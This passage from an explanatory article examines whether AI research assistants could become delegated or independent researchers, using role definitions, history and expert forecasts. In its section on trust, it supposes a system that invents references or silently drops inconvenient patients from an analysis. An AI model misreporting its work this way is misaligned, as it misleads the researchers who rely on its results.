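# Can AI research assistants be expected to take on a distinct research role in the next ten to twenty years?

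## What a distinct research role would be

AI research assistants are computer systems that carry out parts of research for people. They search the literature, write code, analyse data, propose hypotheses, draft papers and, when connected to laboratory equipment, choose and run experiments. Most of the general-purpose ones are built on language models, and they spread through the sciences after ChatGPT's public release in late 2022. Computers had helped with discovery for decades before that, mostly through programs that each handled one narrow kind of problem.

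A distinct research role is the kind that a graduate student has and a microscope, though useful, does not. It is an open question whether AI systems will take on such a role by about 2046. The answer may well differ between mathematics and medicine, and it depends on how much of a researcher's work the role is taken to include.

### Language models, agents and research assistant systems

A language model is a program that predicts text. Byun and Stuhlmüller, who worked at Ought, the organisation that built the research tool Elicit, give an example in an essay for the OECD. After the words "The dog chased the", the model GPT-3 gave "cat" a probability of 12%, "man" 6%, "car" 5% and "ball" 4%. A model learns such probabilities from an enormous body of text. It predicts what comes next, and after each wrong prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right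 continuation more likely.

Predicting text is useful because many tasks can be written as an unfinished text. If a prompt gives two definitions, each followed by the word it defines, and then a third definition with nothing after it, the most likely continuation is the missing word. When Byun and Stuhlmüller tried this exercise, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, produced nonsense, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, got the word right. Developers now start by training a model to predict text and then train it further by rewarding helpful or correct answers, so prediction no longer fully describes what a current model does.

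An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). The tools are other software, such as a search engine, a statistics package or the controls of a laboratory robot. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Nobody has to type between steps, so an agent can work through a long job. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) describes the larger systems that people now build this way, in which a planner splits a goal into tasks, executors call the tools, critics check assumptions and outputs, and a shared memory stores decisions and open questions.

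"Research assistant system" is the wider term, covering any AI system, usually a language model with tools, that carries out parts of research for people, whether it works through a long job or only answers when someone asks. The line between assistants and agents is not sharp. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) treats them as points on a continuum and observes that some products commonly called assistants already behave like agents.

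Names are a poor guide to a system's role. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) uses "Automated Research Assistant" for a system that runs whole stages of a project on its own once people have supplied the hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reserves "AI scientific assistant" for a system that works under close human direction.

### Three levels of role

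Asking who makes the choices is more informative. Suppose a medical research group has ten years of hospital records and wants to know whether a common blood-pressure drug slows Parkinson's disease.

The researchers ask a **task assistant** for one thing at a time, check each result, and join the steps together themselves. The system finds earlier studies of the drug, and a researcher reads them. It writes code that selects the right patients from the records, and a researcher tests the code. It fits a statistical model that the researchers have picked, and later it tidies their draft.

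A **delegated researcher** gets the question and the records and returns a finished study. To do this, it has to make many choices that nobody specified. It must decide which patients count as having taken the drug, and whether "slower" means a later need for stronger medication or a better score on a movement test. It must also choose a fair comparison, because people with high blood pressure differ from people without it in age, weight and much else. If the dose is missing from a third of the records, it must find a way to handle the missing data or drop those patients. Reasonable scientists would make these choices differently, which could change the answer.

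An **independent researcher** also picks the question. It might notice the pattern in the records while working on something else, judge that it deserves more effort than twenty other leads, and drop it six months later when the effect fades in a second hospital's data. This takes research judgement, the ability to tell which questions, methods and results deserve further work.

If the group went on to a clinical trial, nurses would still give the drug and doctors would still examine the patients, whichever of the three levels the system's role was at. A system can therefore have a role at a high level in a field where people do all the physical work.

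King, who built one of the first robot scientists, has a finer scale that ranks systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. His level 1, "task autonomy", matches the task assistant. At level 2 the system links several tasks, but people keep stepping in to select and approve, so the work isn't yet delegated. Levels 3 and 4 both describe the delegated researcher. At level 3 the system chooses and runs experiments, but people fix the question and the set of possible experiments. At level 4 it also formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain. Level 5, where the system identifies important problems by itself, is the independent researcher. The gap between levels 3 and 4 is wide, and claims that a system "does research autonomously" often don't make clear which of the two its makers mean.

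King also warns that autonomy and ability are separate. A level 3 system may make an important discovery, and a level 5 system may produce work that is trivial or wrong.

### Three tests

For that reason a high level of autonomy does not by itself amount to a role. Three tests together come closer:

- The system completes a part of research that a person would otherwise do.
- Its own choices shape the result.
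- Other people rely on the output after checking it, without redoing the work.

A statistics package passes the first test and fails the second, because it does the arithmetic but the researcher chooses the method. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, does well on the first test and the third. Its public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists use them without repeating the prediction. But people defined the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, and the measure of success. As King puts it, a useful predictor "is not automatically a scientist". AlphaFold has still changed biology more than any AI system with a better claim to a role of its own, so importance is not a reliable sign of a distinct role.

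The third test is the easiest for a fluent language model to appear to pass while failing. In the Parkinson's example, a colleague who receives a statistical analysis from a trusted co-author reads it, looks over the code, asks about anything odd and then builds on it. If the analysis comes from a system that sometimes invents a reference or leaves out inconvenient patients without reporting it, the colleague may have to repeat the whole analysis, and the system will have saved very little work. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that scientific publishing depends on authors checking their own work before they submit it and taking responsibility for it, so that reviewers need only take a second look. Someone also has to do that first check when a machine produces the work.

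The work needed to check a result varies widely by field. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written as code, can make checking a proof take far less work than discovering it. Seriously checking a claim about a drug may require another study with other patients.

A task assistant typically passes only the first test. The second comes with delegation, and an assistant at any level must earn the third through a record of reliable work. A distinct role therefore begins with the delegated researcher, provided people have good reason to trust its work. Choosing the questions is a further step that many human researchers, including most doctoral students, do not fully take, even though they have a real role in science.

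### Six phases of research work

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a more exact way to describe "a part of research". O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and their tasks, which economists use to track automation. Its entry for computer scientists is too coarse for this purpose; the first task listed is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore drew up their own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories, for the work of a company that builds the most advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the same categories to the company's own staff and describes what each covers. The right-hand column below applies the categories to the drug study.

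| Phase | In an AI company | In the Parkinson's study |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether this drug deserves the next six months, and when to give up |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Which patients to compare, and what counts as slower disease |
| Build | Code and datasets | Cleaning the records, writing the analysis program |
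| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Executing the analysis; in a trial, treating and measuring patients |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Whether the difference is real, and what else might explain it |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The paper, and the replies to its reviewers |

A delegated researcher handles every stage of a project from design to communication, and an independent one also sets the priorities. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", but people still set the research priorities there.

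Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything; at 4, the system completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. The ratings are its researchers' own impressions, and they call the scheme a first attempt. The scheme also fits some fields badly. It has no task that corresponds to recruiting patients or getting ethics committee approval, which can take up much of a medical study. Epoch AI also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

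High ratings on single tasks are not enough for a distinct role, either. A system could score 4 on fifty of the sixty tasks and still be a task assistant if a person had to carry the work from each task to the next and notice when a task had gone wrong.

### From Licklider to Elicit

The hope that machines would take over part of research is about as old as computing. In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. Each experimenter had defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently, so he spent several hours calculating to make the figures comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to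 see the answer. He was more troubled that his choice of problems had depended largely on whether the clerical work was feasible.

The 85% figure comes from one man observing himself, and Licklider admitted that the sampling was inadequate. The division of labour he drew from it has lasted. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between, which effectively makes the computer a task assistant. He did not expect the arrangement to be permanent. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little significant thinking on their own before 1980, which left perhaps fifteen years to use the partnership, and Licklider remarked that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

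Programs that searched for scientific laws appeared in the late 1970s and 1980s. The best known, BACON, took tables of measurements and looked for combinations of variables that stayed constant. For a gas at a fixed temperature, the table might list pressures of 1, 2 and 4 units and volumes of 12, 6 and 3. One column rises as the other falls, so the program tries multiplying them and gets 12 every time. This is Boyle's law, which *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) gives as an example of what a later version, BACON.4, could find. BACON showed that a mechanical search can reproduce one piece of scientific reasoning. But people had written every rule it followed, and physicists already knew the laws it found, so nobody had to decide whether to rely on them.

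The robot scientist Adam went much further in the 2000s. King and his colleagues used it to look for the unidentified genes that code for certain known yeast enzymes. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to derive candidate genes. It then chose experiments that would distinguish between the candidates, grew the yeast strains with its own robotics, read the results and revised the probability of each hypothesis. According to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about genes for 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them.

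King calls his own creation, Adam, the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. The claim is fair only within narrow limits, because people had supplied most of what made the discoveries possible. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its biologists helped construct the metabolic model, designed the experiments' basic format and growth conditions, and later worked out why human scientists had missed these genes. Gusev and Bernal Neira also stress that engineers had fixed Adam's search space and hardware in advance.

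Adam passed the first two of the three tests. It did work that a geneticist would otherwise have done, and its choices mattered within the space it had. It did not pass the third. *The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper announcing the results, reports that the researchers confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments, which was proper caution with a new kind of instrument but also meant redoing the work. Adam's successor, Eve, led to today's closed-loop laboratories, in which software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results determine the next choice.

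In 2022, Elicit had no laboratory and generated no hypotheses, but it could take a question from any field. Given a question such as "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?", it found relevant papers, summarised in a sentence how each abstract bore on the question, flagged the randomised controlled trials, and extracted the population, intervention and outcome. If the researcher marked some papers as useful, it followed citations to and from those papers to find more. Much of this is the preparatory labour that Licklider had complained about, and Byun and Stuhlmüller quote him at length. They also acknowledge that GPT-3 on its own sometimes made things up and that language models were "far from automating research".

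Their essay then describes how research might work ten years later, in about 2032. Researchers might run a "laboratory" of AI assistants. Some assistants would have less expertise than the researcher and do work that now goes to interns or contractors, such as extracting data from papers. Others with more expertise than the researcher might explain the limits of superconducting electronics as a professor would to a student, or combine many experts' rules of thumb to judge whether a finding is trustworthy. A further group would help divide up the work, assign parts of it to other assistants and evaluate the results. The researcher would ideally stay "in the architect's seat" and could inspect any sub-task.

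Most of this is delegated research, with one person directing a hierarchy of machines and little independent research by the machines themselves. Some assistants would represent the researcher's preferences about which questions to pursue, but Byun and Stuhlmüller thought of them as amplified extensions of the person, with no separate identity. They were also building a product on this plan, which gave them a reason to favor it.

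They did see a risk that language models might become good enough to speed up writing while remaining poor at weighing arguments and evidence. Academic careers reward publication, so researchers who used the models to publish weak papers quickly would then gain an advantage over those who took their time.

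## What experts and forecasters expect

Nobody could have marked Licklider's guess of "10 or 500" years right or wrong. Modern forecasters first set a question, with a date and a rule for deciding the answer, and then give a probability or a range. Several groups have done this for AI and research. Their dates run from 2027 to 2116, partly because the groups disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things.

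### Where the numbers come from

The most detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as people policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Panelists give probabilities for yes-or-no events. For quantities, such as the share of papers that use AI, they give a low, a middle and a high value, where the middle is the value they consider the truth equally likely to fall above or below. The institute reports the median across panelists.

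Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the expectations of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. This makes it less likely that self-interest leads people with careers in AI, especially company staff, to overrate it, but it can't rule out a bias that all four groups share.

The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They have less at stake in AI than the people who build it. But they proved their skill by forecasting world politics, and it may not carry over to predicting the state of AI in 2040.

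Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone take part and combine the participants' forecasts. Unlike surveys, they update constantly, but their participants are self-selected and their questions have to interest many people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes such sites for covering only a small sample of general-interest questions, and for detailed resolution rules that can frustrate anyone who wants a plain answer.

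AI developers know the most about unreleased systems, but they often publish targets, which are statements of intent with no probability attached. Ambitious targets also help a company attract investors and staff, and the company usually judges for itself whether it has met them.

### The panel's forecasts for science

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public to a survey on science that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025.

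One of its questions concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, of which mathematicians have solved one. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The forecasts for 2040 varied widely. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%, including the most sceptical tenth, who put it at 10% or less.

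Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems. They also pointed to AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and argued that mathematics suits AI because people can verify the answers. Those with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician for a whole career and probably needs new concepts. Some noted that AI systems solved fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. That argument no longer holds, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated in September 2026.

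The sceptics also pointed out that the Clay institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize. In the only case so far, it took more than seven years. OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven prize problems, may therefore come too late for the 2027 date even if it holds up.

The question also covers more than one level of role. A system that proves the theorem after a mathematician gives it the problem is a delegated researcher, while one that "substantially assists" might be a task assistant that is very good at searching special cases. Neither system would have chosen the problem. LEAP's analysis shows that forecasters with high estimates tended to read "substantially assists" generously and those with low estimates tended to read it strictly, so some of the spread in forecasts reflects different readings of the question.

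The second question asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, judging by their abstracts. The share in 2022 was about 3%, and the median expert expected about 30%. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 15% to 50%. High forecasters expected AI to become a standard tool in data-heavy fields such as particle physics and medical imaging. Several low forecasters expected AI to become so ordinary that authors would stop mentioning it in abstracts, which would lower the measure even as use rose. Others cited unreliable systems, reluctant senior researchers and, in medicine, privacy rules. They also noted that medicine has many observational studies, for which they thought existing statistical methods worked better. This forecast applies at most to the task assistant, since a paper can count as AI-engaged even if its authors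 used AI only as an instrument.

The institute asked what share of sales of recently approved US medicines would come from drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. The median expert predicted 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, superforecasters predicted 45% and the public 15%. This was one of the few questions on which superforecasters were clearly more optimistic than the experts.

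Forecasters who gave high estimates relied on early reports that such drugs pass the first phase of human trials more often than usual, and on the chance that one enormous success could dominate sales. Those who gave low estimates thought the advantage disappeared in the second phase, and stressed that a new drug typically takes more than ten years to get through the approval process. If that holds, most of the "recently approved" drugs of 2040 will have left the discovery stage by about 2030, so the forecast is in effect about how pharmaceutical companies use AI in the next few years. A drug could qualify because a chemist used a program to rank candidate molecules, so the forecast does not require a system to choose anything.

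Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers, across all the questions in LEAP's first three surveys that allowed people to express uncertainty. The panel median is therefore a poor guide to what experts believe, because they often don't share a belief.

### AI research and general AI

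In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's effect on AI research itself. One question was what share of the difficult programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) the best system would solve. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Such programming is one task within research, so the forecast is relevant to AI's role as a task assistant.

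A much smaller survey was more relevant to the delegated researcher. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the institute to question 8 experts and 10 superforecasters soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. Respondents estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

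METR then asked how the answers would change if AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Both groups would have learned little from success on a benchmark of day-long tasks, since many expected it anyway. METR cautions that the numbers are fragile because they come from eighteen people. Still, the result suggests both groups agree that the important evidence would be whether AI can do long projects in which nobody has laid out the steps.

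LEAP's survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a demanding standard for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. Such a system would be able to do an independent researcher's desk work in any field.

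The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047 as their median year. People often quote the 2050 figure without mentioning that it is conditional. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only some years later. A straight line between the overall chances for 2039 and 2050 gives about one in three by 2046.

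Metaculus forecasters expected general AI much sooner. In late July 2026, the median forecasts on the site's AGI questions were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Neither question is about research. The second requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, among other things, so a delay in robotics would push the date back even if AI were already running whole studies.

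The newest survey of researchers used an even looser definition of AGI. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 26.2% said AI that improves itself with little human help already exists. However, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the answers are consistent only if some respondents had quite different systems in mind.

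### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's first survey, in mid-2025, included a question about three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, which produced the panel's most disputed result. In the "slow" scenario, AI fits the role of a task assistant. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and cleans and analyses data, but it rarely finds new and workable solutions to hard problems, and breakthroughs still come from laboratories that people run. In the "rapid" scenario, AI fits at least the role of a delegated researcher, because it compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures on its own.

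Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was.

A share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" in 2030. She answers 23%, yet she thinks there is almost no chance that the panel as a whole will see rapid progress. Another panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. He may also answer 23%, and readers can't tell the two views apart from the published average.

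The institute used the unusual form because no objective test can settle which of three long descriptions fits the world best. The panel's later vote serves as the answer, so the institute can reward people who predicted it well. One of the report's authors defended reading the result as the probability that a scenario would be the best match, but the institute changed its wording. The report now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". A comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, credits the blogger titotal with a full analysis of the error.

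Critics also objected to the scenarios themselves. The slow one includes household robots that make coffee and AI that handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no option that matched. The same author, not speaking officially for the institute, answered that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The objection has some merit, because calling that much progress "slow" may have led people to choose faster scenarios. The confusion between votes and probabilities is more serious, since it means the 23% can't serve as an estimate of how likely AI is to be doing whole research projects by 2030. The later AGI question avoids this problem because respondents estimate the probability that a majority will agree.

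### Shorter forecasts from in and around the companies

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance work on deep learning and alignment. That describes at least a delegated researcher in one field, though the wording leaves open whether the system or its managers would choose the questions. In September 2026, a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others gave a similar date. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some extrapolations, which they called tentative, point to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028, which would also be delegated research.

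The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a year. The group now forecasts two milestones. An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather do its research with only AI than with only the world's best human researchers. The coder handles one phase of research, but the superhuman researcher also has to choose its questions, which makes it an independent researcher in the field of AI.

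AI Futures Project's forecast dates have changed considerably. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The dates barely changed in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. Eli Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

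The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks investigating how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues use. Human researchers still directed the work, and much of the gain came from their use of AI as an assistant.

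From there the group tried several methods. Extending the trend in AI's "research taste", the group's term for research judgement, in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gave mid-2028. The group's existing computer model gave February 2027 when limited to simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

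These dates are less independent than they look because most of them rely on the same year of data from one company. Some of that data consists of employees' impressions. Before November, a speed-up this large had a chance of less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. The February date therefore comes from the unusual runs of a model that had just been badly wrong, and the group says it has no firm explanation for the error. Outsiders also cannot properly check the underlying evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

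Others who took the METR assessment seriously drew weaker conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the extrapolations. He argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so he and the AI Futures Project are partly looking at different companies.

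### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a forecasting tournament. AI achieved gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Both groups also underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

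LEAP's forecasts have followed the same pattern. Soon after its survey on AI research closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard programming problems, the score the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. The jump was smaller than the percentage suggests. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set held only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. In the spring of 2026 the panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected the 80% horizon for software tasks to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

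Specialists have also underestimated the acceleration of AI R&D. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later analysis raised this to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also discusses forecasters who overestimated progress.

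Nearly all these tests concern benchmarks, and none of the forecasts about a research role has reached its target date, so the results don't justify splitting the difference between the panels and the scenario writers. A person can underestimate exam scores and still be right about how long it takes before a hospital trusts an AI system to design a study. Epoch AI notes that some people expect AGI late because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, while others expect scores to rise quickly but think they are weak evidence of how close AGI is. Only the first group has to change its mind when a score jumps. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecaster by a careers advice organisation, judges none of their forecasts especially reliable, though every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

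### Why one forecast gives 2028 and another 2050

The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a similar survey the year before, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

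The forecasts in the table differ at least as much in what they ask for.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Level and field | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather rely only on AI than on the best human researchers without it | Independent researcher, in AI research | 2027 |
| OpenAI | The company builds an automated AI researcher | At least a delegated researcher, in AI research | March 2028 (target) |
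| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI can carry out months-long research projects | Delegated researcher | Mid-2028 (tentative) |
| LEAP, papers | About 30% of papers are AI-engaged | Task assistant or instrument, in physics, materials science and medicine | 2030 |
| LEAP, drugs | 25% of sales of recently approved drugs come from AI-discovered ones | Task assistant or higher, in drug discovery | 2040 |
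| LEAP, mathematics | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | Task assistant or delegated researcher, in mathematics | 2040 (60% chance) |
| AI Impacts | Machines outperform people at every task | Independent researcher, in all fields, with the physical work | 2047 |
| LEAP, AGI | AI outperforms leading professionals in every desk-based occupation | Independent researcher, in all fields, without the physical work | 2050 (if before 2100) |

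OpenAI's target and LEAP's date for AGI could both be right. In 2028 OpenAI might have a system that runs entire machine-learning experiments, which are programs that return results within hours or days. The same system might still be worse than good tax lawyers or hospital administrators at their jobs, or cost twenty times as much. AI would then hold a distinct research role in at least one field while LEAP's standard for AGI remained unmet, perhaps for decades.

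Definitions don't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work, a standard roughly as high as LEAP's. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. The panel answered six months before the METR assessment appeared, and some members have probably changed their minds since. But the two groups also disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project expects such a system to improve itself quickly until it can do all other desk work too. Someone who doubts this can accept an early date for automated AI research and still expect the automation of chemistry and history research to take much longer.

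## The capabilities the role needs and how fast they are improving

The forecasts differ partly because researchers have measured some of the abilities behind a research role far better than others. A delegated researcher has to find and understand earlier work, run analyses, keep a project coherent for weeks or months, notice unsound results and use research judgement. Many fields also need someone or something to carry out physical experiments. Researchers have tested AI on coding and data analysis for several years, but they have only a few results from 2026 on research judgement and almost nothing comparable on laboratory work.

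### Literature and data analysis

Tests of how well language models search the literature have given discouraging results. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a benchmark of literature discovery on which models found less than a tenth of the hard targets. Searching the full text of papers worked clearly better than searching the open web, so part of the problem is access. In another test, 18 models each received a paper and a possible earlier source, and had to decide whether the paper's task, problem and method were new. Their verdicts were often right, but the evidence and reasoning they gave supported those verdicts much less often, so a scientist would still have to read both papers before relying on a verdict. These results are already somewhat old, since all the models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026.

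The evidence on data analysis is better, because a program can check an agent's output against a known answer and anyone can rerun the test on newer models. Gusev and Bernal Neira collected four benchmarks with scores from more than one generation of models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproducing published computational results | 21% (2024) | 78% (a model from late 2025) |
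| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 17% (October 2024) | 64% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics problems | Under 2% (November 2024) | 88% (Claude Fable 5.1) and 98% (GPT-6 Astra), September 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 70 tasks from real research workflows | 10% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 22% (GPT-5.6 Sol), mid-2026 | 53% (Claude Fable 5.1) and 65% (GPT-6 Astra), September 2026 |

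The two FrontierMath results come from different sets of problems, and the later set is the revised Tier 4. On Terminal-Bench Science, the benchmark's team measured the two lower scores, while the developers reported the two higher ones themselves. But the gains are too large for these differences to explain.

Results on Terminal-Bench Science mostly concern the task assistant, because its tasks are workflows that working scientists had already run, such as fitting a model or running a simulation. The question and a correct solution existed beforehand. Whole studies were much harder for the models of early 2026. On PRBench, no agent reproduced a physics paper from beginning to end. On NatureBench, which takes its tasks from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, agents matched the published results in only a minority of cases. Both sets of results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra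 and Claude Fable 5.1.

Good scores on single tasks don't show that an assistant can complete a whole study, partly because errors accumulate over a long project. If a study has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and nobody repairs a failed step, the study succeeds about one time in ten.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best available measure of whether a system can complete long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks to 228. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person from a second to more than 20 hours.

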